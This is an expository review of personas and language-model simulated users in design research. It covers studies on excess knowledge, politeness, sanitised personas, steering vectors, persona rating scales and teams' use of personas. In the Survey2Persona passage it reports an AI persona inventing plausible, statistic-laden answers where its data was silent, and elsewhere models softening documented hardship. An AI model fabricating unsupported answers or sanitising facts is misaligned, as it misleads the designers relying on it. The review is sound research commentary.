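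A model from the same family as Luna decided what was correct, so it may have shared Luna's mistakes. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged a sample of the challenges instead, Luna still disputed the incorrect ones about twice as often as the correct ones. When told to use only what the user had shown they knew, Luna disputed fewer endorsements of the user's mistaken beliefs (41 per cent, down from 57), but it disputed incorrect challenges about as often as before. Showing it real users' replies to similar messages made its overall rate of disagreement more realistic but did not make it respond to challenges and endorsements as real users do.

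School tests give a cleaner measure of excess knowledge, because every question has a right answer. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used about 72,000 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in the fourth to sixth grades had given to questions on short texts. Six models read the texts and answered as a typical fifth-grader, after a warning that the pupil "may not always answer correctly". Real pupils got 69 per cent right, and the models got 96 to 99 per cent. Random guessing got 38 per cent right, but its distribution of individual scores was still closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

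The word "typical" may account for part of this. If two thirds of children get a question right, the most typical answer is the correct one, and a model that gave the most typical answer to every such question would get full marks. Its error would be more a loss of variation than an excess of knowledge, but the simulated child still could not show a publisher which questions are too hard.

Balog and Bakken had more success when they restricted what the model could use. The model first extracts a limited number of statements from the text, then has to answer from those statements alone, like a child who remembers only part of a page. This brought the scores of several models significantly closer to the pupils' scores. The same approach might work for Shannon, who doesn't understand email. The researcher would withhold technical information from the model instead of telling it to act as if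 it didn't have it.

### Too patient to leave

Real users often stop without explanation, whether or not they have what they wanted. Naous and colleagues had models predict where real conversations ended, and scored them with a measure that penalises both missed endings and premature ones. GPT-4o scored 1.4 out of 100 because it almost never ended a conversation.

Simulated users are also more polite than real ones. In tests of AI agents, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39 per cent of simulated users' messages and 20 per cent of human ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated customers never became truly frustrated.

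Politeness may be harmless in itself, and Seshadri and colleagues reduced it somewhat with a prompt. Patience matters more to a design team. Suppose a sign-up form has ten steps, and a tenth of the real customers who reach each step give up there. About 35 per cent would finish (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Simulated customers who never give up would all finish, so the simulation would give the team no reason to shorten the form.

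### Failures that don't appear

Nielsen Norman Group, a user research consultancy, compared simulated interviewees with real ones. ArnoldIT's *Market Research Shortcut* (2024) reports that Maria Rosala and Kate Moran questioned simulated users from ChatGPT and the commercial service Synthetic Users, and got markedly different answers from those of real people. The simulated users said they had finished all their online courses, but according to the design firm ZURB, a real person had finished "three out of seven". Radical Product adds that the simulated users said they took part in course forums to deepen their understanding and meet other learners, whereas real users avoided the forums and called the interactions "contrived".

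The simulated answers describe an ideal student. A company that believed them might invest in the forums and see no need to help people return to a course they had abandoned. As Radical Product points out, Nielsen Norman Group earns its money from research with real users, so it had a reason to be critical. The comparison was also small. But the difference in course completion is easy to check, since most companies that sell courses know how many customers finish them.

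Models also leave out people's problems when they write personas. *Generative AI personas considered harmful?* (Amin, Salminen and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Sattele and Ortiz (2024) of Iztapalapa, a part of Mexico City where residents struggle to get water. Sattele and Ortiz supplied local news articles and pictures, but the generated personas still lived in "vibrant and grateful" communities. The descriptions left out documented problems with infrastructure and tensions between residents, and some put Iztapalapa in the wrong part of the city. A designer working on water storage would have learnt little from them about how a household copes when the supply fails.

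The researchers had provided articles on the subject, so lack of information can't fully explain this omission. Habits from instruction tuning are a likely cause, and Amin and colleagues also suspect safety filters and carefully selected training data. The 450 addiction personas that GPT-4 wrote for Salminen and colleagues also made addiction look milder than it is. When Amin and colleagues asked 17 persona experts about twenty possible problems with generated personas, "over-sanitization" received the second-highest rating, 5.82 out of 7, after invented facts at 5.94. These ratings measure the experts' concern, not how often models leave out unpleasant facts.

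### Do better assistants make worse users?

If these habits come from training a model to be a good assistant, a better assistant might be a worse simulated user. In the reading test, the more capable model in each pair was further from the pupils' score of 69 per cent. GPT-5.4 got 97.4 per cent right, compared with 95.8 for the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 98.5, compared with 97.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

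Naous and colleagues found the same in one of their tests. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, stayed in role in 80 per cent of conversations. GPT-4o did so in only 39 per cent, and in the rest it answered the question it had just asked.

Their results suggest that a better assistant isn't reliably a better simulated user. Their own summary, that better assistants yield worse simulators, is too strong for the data. They compared a larger and a smaller model from both the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families on six measures. By their published scores, the larger model did better on three of the six in each family, though some differences are tiny and the paper's own count is lower. Better assistants do worst as simulators where real people are limited in some way, as children are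 in reading. Elsewhere capability may help, since a model has to understand a complaint before it can react to it as a customer would.

Naous and colleagues also have more direct evidence on instruction tuning. They trained Llama models to write users' messages, starting from either the untuned or the instruction-tuned version, and measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts real messages better. The smaller model's perplexity was 10.3 when trained from the untuned version and 18.5 from the tuned one. The larger model's was 7.4 and 27.3. Starting from the tuned version was therefore worse for both models, especially the larger one.

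But without this extra training, the instruction-tuned versions predicted users' messages better than the untuned ones. Researchers who give life stories to untuned models may avoid some of the assistant's habits, but they can't assume an untuned model will imitate users well by default.

### Learning the user's side

Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b to write a user's next message to an assistant, whereas an ordinary assistant learns to write the reply. Its training data came from about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. A conversation with three user messages provides four examples, one for each message and one for a marker that ends the conversation, so the model also learns when people leave.

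The model also needs a goal to simulate a user with a particular task. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what each user wanted, without the details. A detailed summary would have let the model copy its messages instead of choosing its own words and deciding what to reveal first.

| Measure | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
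| Overlap with the words of the summary | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Predicting where conversations end (0–100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | not applicable |
| Detector's confidence that a human wrote the text | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | not measured |
| Keeping to the original question | 71.0% | 94.7% | not measured |

GPT-4o had a careful prompt, with instructions to spread information over several messages, keep them short and make the occasional typing error. UserLM-8b still did better on every measure, though it is a small model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

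The researchers then had simulated users bring 65 mathematics and programming tasks to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant scored 74.6 per cent when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but no real people brought these tasks to the assistant, so UserLM-8b could be harder to help than a real user. UserLM-8b added demands that weren't in the task, such as a particular function name, far more often than GPT-4o did (43.8 against 1.1 per cent on the researchers' measure).

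A further difficulty for persona work is that UserLM-8b imitates ChatGPT users in general. Its training provides little information about how they would answer an interviewer, and none specific to an accountant at a spa in Arizona. Naous and colleagues suggest training further versions on data from particular groups, but they acknowledge that this data is hard to collect in large amounts.

Companies also train new assistants by having them talk to simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that this work has consistently relied on models prompted to play a role. An assistant trained this way learns mostly from talking to another assistant, and may be badly prepared for customers who write a few words and leave.

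### Adjusting the model from inside

Another approach changes the model while it is writing. A model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models reflect on each of 720 real conversations twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. Both reflections covered the same conversation, so subtracting the average assistant activations from the average user activations should remove the subject matter and leave the difference between the roles.

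The result is a direction, which the researchers can add to the model's activations as it writes:

new activations = old activations + strength × size of old activations × user direction

The adjustment had a large effect on the style of Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for how closely its requests resembled those of real users rose from 1.5 to 3.8. Asked to request help with flat-pack furniture, the unadjusted model wrote a long sentence about reviewing the manual, organising the parts and putting everything together securely. The adjusted model wrote, "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture", and asked for guidance. Most of the 20 assistant-like traits the researchers examined, such as being cooperative and accommodating, pointed away from the user direction, though only modestly. This supports the view that the assistant's habits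 make it harder for the model to play a user.

The adjustment helped much less with patience. The researchers had the model read real conversations one turn at a time and predict when the user would give up. At full strength, it predicted that users would abandon 67 per cent of the conversations, up from 48, and often that they would leave at the beginning. It never picked the right turn in more than 6 per cent of the conversations. In a simulation of maths tutoring, the adjustment exaggerated the behaviour that the prompts asked for by an average of 18 percentage points compared with real students, and could obscure the differences between individual profiles. The adjustment shifts every persona towards an average user in the same way, so it is of limited help to a team that wants to know how Shannon differs from Kathleen.

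### One model behind every persona

A designer who writes a voice-control enthusiast and a colleague who writes a sceptic will notice that they disagree, and the disagreement may send them to look for data. Designers' errors also partly cancel when the team combines several opinions. Suppose each designer overrates an idea by a shared amount *b* plus a personal amount that averages zero across designers and has standard deviation *s*. If *n* designers judge independently, their average has an expected squared error of:

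b² + s²/n

Adding designers reduces the second term but not the first, the shared error, which can be substantial. Sim, Radka and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Default Persona During Design*, found that people tend to describe the users of several technologies as men unless told otherwise, and that experts share this stereotype. Ten such designers in a meeting may all picture a man, so none of them would correct the others.

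When a single model simulates every customer, nearly all of the error from this habit is shared. If the habit makes each simulated customer rate an idea one point too high, the average of 1,000 customers will also be one point too high. The usual margin of error will still be tiny, because it reflects only how much the answers differ from each other. Asking a second persona doesn't provide a second opinion as asking a second designer does, because the same training shapes both personas' answers.

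Using several models helps somewhat, since Huang's five simulators differed a great deal in how often they disagreed. But developers train most assistants to be helpful and well informed, so they will share some errors. A team could also measure how far a model's ratings differ from real customers' ratings and subtract the difference. That would work if the model rated every idea one point too high, because the ranking of the ideas would still be right. But if it praises good and bad ideas alike, as GPT-4 seems to have done when it played Alice, subtraction can't recover the ranking.

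## Believing a persona without checking it

A team that corrects simulated ratings against real customers' ratings accepts that the simulation can be wrong. But Chapman and Milham could think of no data that would prove a design persona false, because everyone admits that the character is invented. If a colleague produces figures showing that the persona Patrick Blakeman has unusual habits for a small-business owner, Patrick's author can reply that the figures don't matter, and nobody can prove otherwise. Chapman and Milham concluded that personas fall outside the scientific method, citing the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could refute.

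### What data can refute

They are right about the character. Patrick does his own accounts if his author writes that he does, just as Sherlock Holmes plays the violin. But a team uses Patrick to draw conclusions about business owners, and those conclusions can be false.

Suppose the team visits ten randomly chosen owners of businesses like Patrick's and finds that only three do their own accounts. This contradicts a claim that 80 per cent of such owners do their own accounts, because if that were true, the chance of finding three or fewer among ten would be less than one in a thousand. The statement that Patrick does his own accounts could still be true, since he could be like those three. Similarly, the team could test a prediction that at least half of the owners who try automatic backup will leave it switched on, whereas no finding could disprove "Patrick would love automatic backup".

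Persona authors rarely write down claims of this kind. When Chapman and Milham looked at how authors had validated their personas, they mostly found reports that people had used the personas. One team couldn't speak to customers because of time, budget and privacy constraints, but still called its persona storyboards "a more powerful tool for communicating customers' needs". Another team reported that its designers sometimes felt they were designing for Richard, their persona. Neither report is evidence that the persona was accurate. Chapman and Milham knew of no case in which data had refuted a persona.

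Arguments about a persona are also hard to settle without a stated claim. Chapman and Milham imagine a senior manager whose sister owns a small business and has different needs from the persona, Patrick. The manager can trust either Patrick or the sister, but one owner's needs can't refute a claim about owners in general, and Patrick's description may not contain such a claim.

Pruitt and Grudin could check their personas better than most teams. Besides visiting users, their team set up a panel of 5,000 people who matched the personas' profiles, and polled them about their habits and their reactions to planned features. Such a poll can refute a prediction about people like Patrick, but it can't show how common they are, because everyone on the panel was chosen for matching a persona. Pruitt and Grudin also saw a risk that teams would use personas to choose participants for later studies and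 to filter out data from people who matched none of them, which would exclude the customers the personas had missed.

### The four proposed tests

Chapman and Milham accepted that the usefulness of personas was open to debate, and they sketched four tests that could help decide it.

| Proposed test | Has anyone run it for design personas? | Has anyone run it for language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Do independent teams write similar personas from the same data? | In part: researchers have compared personas that different people wrote from the same data | In part: researchers have compared personas that different models wrote from census facts |
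| Can researchers tell personas based on real data from personas based on invented data? | Not directly | Not directly, but people have tried to tell human-written personas from model-written ones |
| Do readers draw the same conclusions about users' behaviour, and are they correct? | Only in part | Yes, by comparing simulated answers with real people's |
| Do teams with personas design more usable products than teams without? | Yes, in several experiments | Rarely |

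A model's conclusions are easier to test than a designer's because the model's answers are on record. To study designers in a comparable way, researchers would have to write down what each designer expected Patrick to do and then find out what business owners did.

Different models don't always give similar results. In Li and colleagues' election experiment, one model leaned right and the others left. A team that used only one of them would not have noticed the difference.

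The test with real and invented data would be fairly cheap to run. A researcher could take a survey and shuffle the answers to each question among the respondents. Each answer would stay as common as before, but the combinations of answers would no longer come from real people. Experts would then read personas based on the original and the shuffled data. If they couldn't tell which were which, their approval of a persona would be weak evidence that its attributes occur together in real people.

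### Why invented people are easy to reason about

Cooper called the power of personas "surprising" but didn't explore where it came from. *Why Personas Work* (Grudin, 2006) draws on psychology to explain it. Pruitt and Grudin had already argued that personas draw on people's everyday skill at predicting each other, and that this skill extends to fiction. Viewers shout advice at television characters and argue about what the characters did off screen. Method actors invent detailed histories for their characters and use them to work out how the characters would behave in a new scene. Pruitt and Grudin think a detailed persona helps programmers and testers in the same way.

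This is their main reason for starting with personas instead of scenarios, which describe someone carrying out a task. In one published scenario, an accountant has to move a large spreadsheet to reach a memo underneath it. A reader learns what happens to the spreadsheet but has little basis for guessing how this accountant would react to a lost password.

Pruitt and Grudin add that people get to know a persona over months, as they do the characters in a long television series, and so come to see more than a stereotype. But a series has writers who keep adding information about the characters. If nobody adds research findings to Patrick's file, any new subtlety the team sees in him comes from its own imagination.

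According to Pruitt and Grudin, people learn to predict others partly because their misjudgements stand out in memory. A designer who misjudges a colleague soon finds out, but Patrick never does anything, so he can't contradict a designer's prediction. With practice, a team may become quicker and more confident at predicting his behaviour without becoming more accurate about business owners.

In one of Pruitt and Grudin's own examples, an experienced software tester who used a persona felt that he was finding "the right kind" of faults, but he had only his impression to support this. They compare him with two support engineers at another company who tested a product as they imagined customers would use it, and who reportedly found more faults than the whole quality-control group. Pruitt and Grudin find the similarity encouraging, but the engineers had years of contact with customers and a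 count of the faults they found.

### What the Persona Perception Scale measures

Researchers often evaluate personas by asking readers for their impressions. One established questionnaire, the Persona Perception Scale, covers eight qualities: credibility, consistency, completeness, clarity, likability, empathy, similarity to the reader, and willingness to use the persona. Readers say how much they agree with statements such as "The persona seemed realistic" and "I could be friends with this persona".

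In *Persona perception scale*, Salminen, Kwak and colleagues (2018) tested an early version of a scale for measuring readers' impressions of personas. Nineteen people rated three personas each. Statements meant to measure the same quality tended to receive similar scores, so the scale seems reliable. A longer paper with the same main title, by Salminen, Santos and colleagues (2020), had 412 respondents.

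A persona can seem credible without being accurate, that is, without closely matching the people it represents. Readers can't judge accuracy unless they know those people. One statement they rate is that the profile contains all the information needed to understand the users. Somebody who has never met the users can't know what is missing, and may give the highest rating to a profile that leaves out the users' main problem.

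A persona's scores can also change while its facts stay the same. *Does a Smile Matter if the Person Is Not Real?* reports an experiment with 2,400 participants in which stock photographs made personas less credible. A smile made a persona seem more similar to the reader, readers liked personas that seemed similar to them more, and they were more willing to use personas they liked. A team could therefore improve its persona's scores by changing the photograph, without learning anything about its users.

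A photograph can even change what readers believe about a persona's problems. Salminen, Şengün and colleagues (2022), in *Can Unhappy Pictures Enhance the Effect of Personas?*, asked 235 participants to propose a product for people who work from home. Each participant saw two personas, one pictured happy and one unhappy. To make the pictures comparable, the researchers used pairs by the same photographer that showed the same model at home with a laptop. The personas were men and women of African, European and Middle Eastern origin.

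The persona seemed more realistic, and seemed to struggle more with remote work, when the person in its picture looked unhappy. When the person looked happy, the persona seemed more outgoing, agreeable, open, conscientious and emotionally stable, and participants used more empathetic language in their design ideas. Some of these effects also varied with the persona's sex and ethnic background.

A team that chooses what to fix based on how badly its persona struggles could therefore change its priorities by changing the persona's picture. The experiment can't show which picture led to a more accurate understanding, because the researchers did not compare participants' impressions with the difficulties of real remote workers.

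### Asking a persona something it has no data on

Unlike a persona on a poster, a persona played by a language model can usually answer questions about subjects its file doesn't cover. Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (2025), in *You Always Get an Answer*, tested whether people notice when such an answer has no basis.

The researchers used Survey2Persona, a system that groups survey respondents with similar answers and has a language model speak for each group. When someone asks a question, the software finds related survey questions and gives the model the group's percentages, which the model is supposed to base its answer on. The researchers created two personas, Linda and Mark, from a Pew Research Center survey of about 10,000 Americans on their attitudes to AI.

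The 54 participants, mostly researchers and engineers, imagined that they worked for an AI company and had to find out seven things about a persona. One was how the persona felt about using generative AI to write social media posts, which the survey didn't cover. The only correct option was therefore that there was no answer, but participants could also choose that the persona favoured this, opposed it, wasn't sure or refused to say.

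The system gave 28 of the 54 participants a plausible answer it had made up, and 16 of them (57 per cent) then chose a wrong option. Only one of the other 26 did. Overall, 31 per cent of participants got the question wrong.

Some of the made-up answers contained statistics on a neighbouring subject. One reply described Linda as sceptical about programs that detect false information on social media, and added that 72 per cent wanted companies to put accurate decisions first. The percentage made the reply look well supported, but it answered a different question. The same reply then admitted that the survey had no specific responses about AI writing. Half of the made-up answers came with an admission like this, and Kaate and colleagues' counts imply that it made a large difference:

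| What the system replied | Participants | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up answer, with no mention of missing data | 14 | 11 |
| A made-up answer and an admission that data was missing | 14 | 5 |
| No made-up answer | 26 | 1 |

The figure of 57 per cent may overstate how many people believed the system. Kaate and colleagues counted "not sure" as wrong because it attributes an opinion to the persona. But one participant said aloud that the persona had "no specific information so I'm not sure", which suggests they understood the problem and chose the wrong option. The figure may also understate how often designers would believe a persona in practice, because the list of options reminded participants that there might be no answer, and a designer in a meeting gets no such reminder.

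Experience with personas or chatbots made no measurable difference, but the main comparison included only 28 people, so the study could have detected only a large effect. It also used just one unanswerable question, and the rates could be quite different for other topics. Participants also examined an ordinary persona profile, but Kaate and colleagues did not compare the two formats in this paper. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people make fewer mistakes with a profile, where they may fill in missing information with a stereotype.

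Kaate and colleagues recommend shorter replies and clear warnings about missing data. They also suggest having the AI check each reply against the data and rewrite it until the data supports it. For the question about social media posts, no rewrite would produce a supported opinion, so the system would also need to be able to stop and say that the data doesn't support an answer.

### Ten personas by people and ten by GPT-4o

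Skilful writing can hide a lack of evidence too. In *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) asked ten people with a background in human-computer interaction to write one persona each. Five of them had never written one. GPT-4o wrote another ten, first as short outlines and then as full descriptions under the same headings. Then 54 members of the public rated all twenty in random order, without knowing who or what had written each one.

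The human writers invented Henriette Bauer, a 72-year-old retired secretary who is afraid of online scams and has kept a smartphone her daughter gave her in a drawer for three years. GPT-4o invented Jane Doe, a 28-year-old digital marketer who likes to try new digital marketing strategies in her free time.

On average, participants could tell the difference. They agreed more strongly that a persona was AI-generated when it was, with a medium effect size. An earlier study by Schuller and colleagues found no significant difference, but it had only 11 participants, and Lazik and colleagues rightly point out that such a result doesn't prove the two kinds are indistinguishable.

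Participants rated the generated personas as more informative, consistent, clear and positive, all with large effects, and as somewhat more stereotypical. The two sets did not differ significantly in how believable, relatable or likable they were. In a study by Jung and colleagues, 148 participants likewise rated personas written with a language model as clearer and more consistent than personas written without one, but also as more credible.

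Neither set of personas was based on user research, so higher ratings for information can't mean that GPT-4o knew more about any group of users. Participants rated the statement that the description contained enough information to design an app for the persona's needs. Jane Doe's profile contains plenty of information, but all of it could be irrelevant to a particular company's customers.

The ratings also did not reflect gaps and imbalances across each set, which someone rating one persona at a time has no reason to notice. All ten generated personas had office jobs, such as software, marketing and management, and none was older than 50. The human-written personas included a firefighter, a gardener, a schoolchild, an unemployed person and several retired people. However, seven of them were men and only two were women, whereas GPT-4o alternated between the sexes.

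Participants said they often suspected AI when a description was relentlessly cheerful or used words such as "honed", and they were usually right. But many also took consistency as a sign of a human author, although participants rated the generated personas as more consistent. One was sure that a person had written the description of Nancy Jackson, a persona generated by GPT-4o, because her interest in travel and cultural diversity seemed so individual. The researchers used simple prompts, and a team could remove several of the clues that a persona was generated by asking the model for plainer writing and a few faults.

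Even a reader who always recognised a model's writing would not know whether a persona was accurate, because a model can base a persona on careful interviews and a person can make everything up, as the ten human writers did.

### How researchers check generated personas

Many researchers publish generated personas without clearly evaluating them. In *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI*, Amin, Salminen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 articles from 2022 to 2025 and found no clear evaluation in 37 of them. Of the other 44, only seven examined what happened when people used the personas, for example whether design decisions or learning improved. About one article in nine explicitly dealt with detecting invented facts.

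Most of the evaluations also couldn't have revealed an inaccurate persona. Human judges took part in 25 of the 44, often by filling in rating scales. Ten articles used automatic measures, such as how varied a description's vocabulary was. Only nine compared the personas with an outside standard, which was not always data about real users. Gupta and colleagues compared personas of technology professionals with real people on LinkedIn, and found that 72 per cent of the personas had attended elite universities, compared with 9 per cent of the real people. A judge who saw only one of these personas would have found its education credible.

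In 12 of the 44 articles, a language model did some of the evaluating, and in some cases the same model had written the personas. Amin and colleagues call this a risk of circularity. If training has made a model likely to describe a poor district as vibrant and grateful, the same training may make it rate that description as realistic. Using a different model to judge is an improvement, but two models can share an error. Some researchers have had a model fill in the Persona Perception Scale, which produces only an estimate of how a person would perceive the persona. Even a real person's impression wouldn't establish that the persona is accurate.

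GPT models appear in 70 of the 81 articles, but many of those 70 also used other models, by the review's own counts. The review's abstract is therefore too strong in stating that 86 per cent of the articles use only GPT models. The heavy reliance on one company's models still matters, because dozens of articles could repeat the same mistake and appear to confirm each other.

Amin and colleagues think the problem has become worse because personas are now so easy to generate. Anyone can produce one in minutes, but evaluating it properly still takes expertise and often access to real users. They also found that about 62 per cent of the articles shared their personas, data or code, which was rare in earlier persona research. This is encouraging because it at least lets other people check those personas later.

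### What persona experiments leave out

Researchers who give personas to language models often don't specify whom the personas represent. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) examined 63 peer-reviewed studies from leading AI and language-processing conferences. Some studies based their personas on detailed survey records, while others used lines such as "I love to go to Disney World". The review makes six recommendations, each addressing a gap in the studies.

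| What researchers should do | What the 63 studies did |
|---|---|
| Define the task | 44% studied personalisation in general, and 16% a specific field such as healthcare |
| Name the population | 43% aimed at an unspecified "general population" |
| Base personas on real data, and disclose what a model generated | 33% reused an existing set of personas unchanged, and 16% made only minor changes |
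| Discuss whether the personas are representative, and whether the experiment resembles real use | 65% did not discuss representativeness, and 60% used artificial interactions |
| Publish all the personas and code | 70% linked to a code repository, but some supplied only examples |
| Explain how the researchers' backgrounds and funding might affect the work | None discussed the researchers' backgrounds in an explicit statement |

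Some of these figures overstate the problem. About 11 per cent of the studies concerned simulations or fictional characters, such as people in films, and a researcher who wants a chatbot to talk like a film character doesn't need a representative sample. Batzner and colleagues also looked for discussion of representativeness only in the main text, so they would have missed anything in an appendix. However, a study that discusses representativeness may still use unrepresentative personas.

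The recommendation to separate representativeness from realistic use is especially helpful. A researcher might copy the ages, incomes and opinions of a perfect sample of Americans into personas, then begin each prompt with "Suppose there is a person who is politically liberal". The personas would represent the population well, but real users hardly ever introduce themselves to a chatbot like that, so the researcher might still learn little about how the chatbot treats liberals who simply ask it for help.

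Naming the population also gives critics a claim they can refute. A survey of American parents of young children can disprove a researcher's claim that a set of simulated users answers as those parents would, but nobody can show that a model has wrongly played "a person who loves Disney World".

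## How teams use personas in place of users

A persona can mislead a team, or make no difference, even when its description is accurate. Suppose a team specifies that its persona, Patrick Blakeman, represents small-business owners in one country, and a survey confirms every claim in his file. The sales department may already have promised a large customer a feature that Patrick would never use. A designer may choose a simpler screen for other reasons and mention Patrick afterwards. A manager may cancel next month's visits to real owners because the team has Patrick. Checking the file more carefully won't reveal any of this, so researchers have to study the people who use personas.

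### Decisions made without the persona

*Personas is not applicable* (Rönkkö, Hellman and colleagues, 2004) describes a mass-market software project in the telecoms industry. Personas had seemed a promising way to bring users' concerns into a product whose many buyers could not take part in designing it. The attempt failed, and Rönkkö and colleagues blame "patterns of dominance" in the industry that the project had not recognised at the time. A more accurate persona would not have solved this kind of problem. A software company that sells to phone manufacturers, for example, will usually put the manufacturers' wishes before those of a persona representing the phone's eventual owner.

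*An Empirical Study Demonstrating How Different Design Constraints, Project Organization and Contexts* (Rönkkö, 2005) compared three software projects. In one, personas had surprisingly little influence on the design. In another, they were useful as a political tool, and in the third, it was doubtful whether they were worth the effort. In all three, the interaction designers used personas in their own discussions and to justify designs to colleagues "after the fact", as if the designs had come from the persona.

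A designer can easily use a detailed persona to justify a design they already prefer. One who wants a short sign-up form can point out that Patrick is busy, and one who wants a longer form can point out that Patrick likes clear instructions. Either way, the meeting minutes will attribute the decision to the persona. Three projects are too few to establish how common this habit is, but they show that a reference to a persona is poor evidence that the persona influenced the design.

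In a 2012 ethnographic study of a design company, Erin Friess examined what designers talked about while making decisions. According to Nielsen and Hansen's *Personas is Applicable* (2014), the designers mostly appealed to their own opinions and impressions, not to the personas. Those who had written the personas mentioned them slightly more, and brought them up at critical moments. Amin and colleagues add that the few references to personas were often superficial or rhetorical.

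A designer can think about a persona without naming it, and an analysis of conversations would miss this. Rönkkö's designers also named personas that had not influenced them, so counting mentions can either understate or overstate a persona's influence. Researchers could learn more by having designers write down their choice before and after reading a persona.

### Why experienced designers set personas aside

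For *How Do Designers and User Experience Professionals Actually Perceive and Use Personas?* (2012), Matthews, Judge and Whittaker interviewed ten designers and four user experience specialists at a large technology company, all of whom had worked with personas. They sorted the participants into three groups.

| Group | People | Use of personas in their own design work | Had created personas |
|---|---|---|---|
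| Champions | 3 | Used the whole persona | 3 |
| Moderates | 6 | Used the job, skills and tools, and ignored most personal details | 2 |
| Pessimists | 5 | None | 0 |

Matthews and colleagues conclude that most of these practitioners used personas to communicate with others and not to design. They did not count the moderates as fully using personas, because they define a persona strictly and think the personal details are what make it one. But a designer who simplifies a feature because the persona has little technical skill is surely designing with the persona, and by that standard nine of the 14 did so. The moderates seem to have kept the attributes that mattered for their decisions. One designer's team no longer cared that a persona called Paul liked cycling, only that he used Microsoft Word to import his test plans.

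The pessimists couldn't see how the research had been turned into a persona, and they wanted to meet users or read the research themselves. They also thought personal details such as hobbies and home life put false limits on the design. One complained that such details create "the illusion that this is a real person" and so make designers more confident without good reason.

Several stories from the interviews show how much authority a persona can have. When a senior engineer disliked a design, a designer replied that it wasn't for him or her but for Rose, a 63-year-old secretary who just wanted to learn the tool. That is a good answer if Rose's difficulties come from research, but it would be just as persuasive if somebody had made them up. In the same designer's group, a colleague announced that two personas, Bob and Jennifer, were having an affair that Bob wanted to keep secret, and this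 story became the basis for a privacy feature. Real users may well have wanted the feature, but an invented story isn't evidence that they did.

Another champion said he would "bend and stretch" a persona as he worked, although Cooper had invented personas so that nobody could stretch the user. He felt able to because he knew the research behind the persona well. All three champions had created personas, so they had learnt about the users before the personas existed. Two had also taken a specialised course in the method. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that the champions' enthusiasm may therefore owe as much to the research or the training as to the finished document. The study also covers just one company, a maker of business software, and relies on people's own accounts of how they work.

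### Thirteen companies in Denmark

Nielsen and Hansen's title and findings both contradict those of Rönkkö and colleagues. Between October 2012 and January 2013, they interviewed 28 people at 13 Danish companies and public bodies and obtained 47 confidential persona descriptions. Five organisations were very satisfied with personas, seven were satisfied, and one had given up on them. Ten used personas to generate ideas and design products, including websites, apps and physical objects. Many had succeeded only after several failed attempts, which they attributed to problems such as a lack of management support.

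The benefit every interviewee mentioned was a common language. One, at a large international company, described meetings where people hardly knew each other, but when somebody said "then Alex would think like this", everyone knew who Alex was.

The study probably makes personas look more successful than they are. Nielsen and Hansen found participants through online groups, newsletters, personal contacts and web searches, and they acknowledge that people with good experiences were more likely to take part. All the interviewees had helped to create personas, as had all three champions in Matthews and colleagues' study. Nielsen and Hansen didn't attend design meetings, so they couldn't check whether mentioning Alex ever changed a decision. The 47 descriptions were typically a page long, with a photograph and much less emphasis on goals than Cooper recommended. They don't show which parts were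 true, and Nielsen and Hansen found it difficult to tell how much was fiction.

Satisfaction was also a poor guide to how much research a company had done. Seven companies had a large amount of data behind their personas, two had a moderate amount and four had none. People were most satisfied at companies with a lot of data or none, and less satisfied at those with a moderate amount. Nielsen and Hansen suggest that companies with no data don't notice what they are missing, but still benefit from having personas to talk about. Thirteen companies are too few to establish this pattern. But if people can be highly satisfied with personas based only on their own assumptions, their satisfaction is weak evidence that the personas are accurate. Agreeing on one imaginary customer may well reduce arguments within a team, even if the team then builds the wrong product.

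The interviewees also had complaints. One put the cost of valid personas at 250,000 to 500,000 kroner, or roughly $45,000 to $90,000 at the time. Some found it hard to remember that personas can't replace meetings with real users. Another interviewee regretted that a persona has no feelings and that "you can't ask them".

### Better designs from students

Interviews can't show whether a team would have designed something worse without its personas. Long (2009), in *Real or Imaginary*, tested whether personas improve designs in a five-week experiment with students at the National College of Art and Design in Dublin. Two groups used personas, while a control group had picture boards of the users' homes and surroundings. The students with personas produced more usable designs and had a significant advantage in the research and early concept stages. Photographs of the personas worked better than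 drawings, and storyboards worked better than written scenarios.

This is better evidence that personas help than the Danish companies' satisfaction, because it concerns the designs themselves. But with only three groups, a few talented students could account for much of the difference. The students also had no sales department or phone manufacturer to overrule them, so the experiment can't show that personas would survive the pressures Rönkkö described.

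The study also doesn't show that the personas had to be accurate. An inaccurate persona might also remind students to keep their screens simple and their buttons consistent. To find out, a researcher could give one group an accurate persona, another a false one, and a third the same facts as the accurate persona in plain notes, and then have real users try the designs. The benefit would come from having a character in mind if the false persona worked as well as the accurate one, and from the information if the plain notes did.

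### Personas that answer back

A language model lets teams ask a persona questions, which addresses a complaint about written personas. Deep and colleagues developed conversational personas, such as the restaurant owner Alice, partly because a fixed document can't adapt as a design changes. A team can also create a simulated user in minutes for very little money. But a simulated user is easier to confuse with research, because a conversation with a simulated Patrick, unlike a poster of him, produces a transcript that looks just like an interview with a real business owner.

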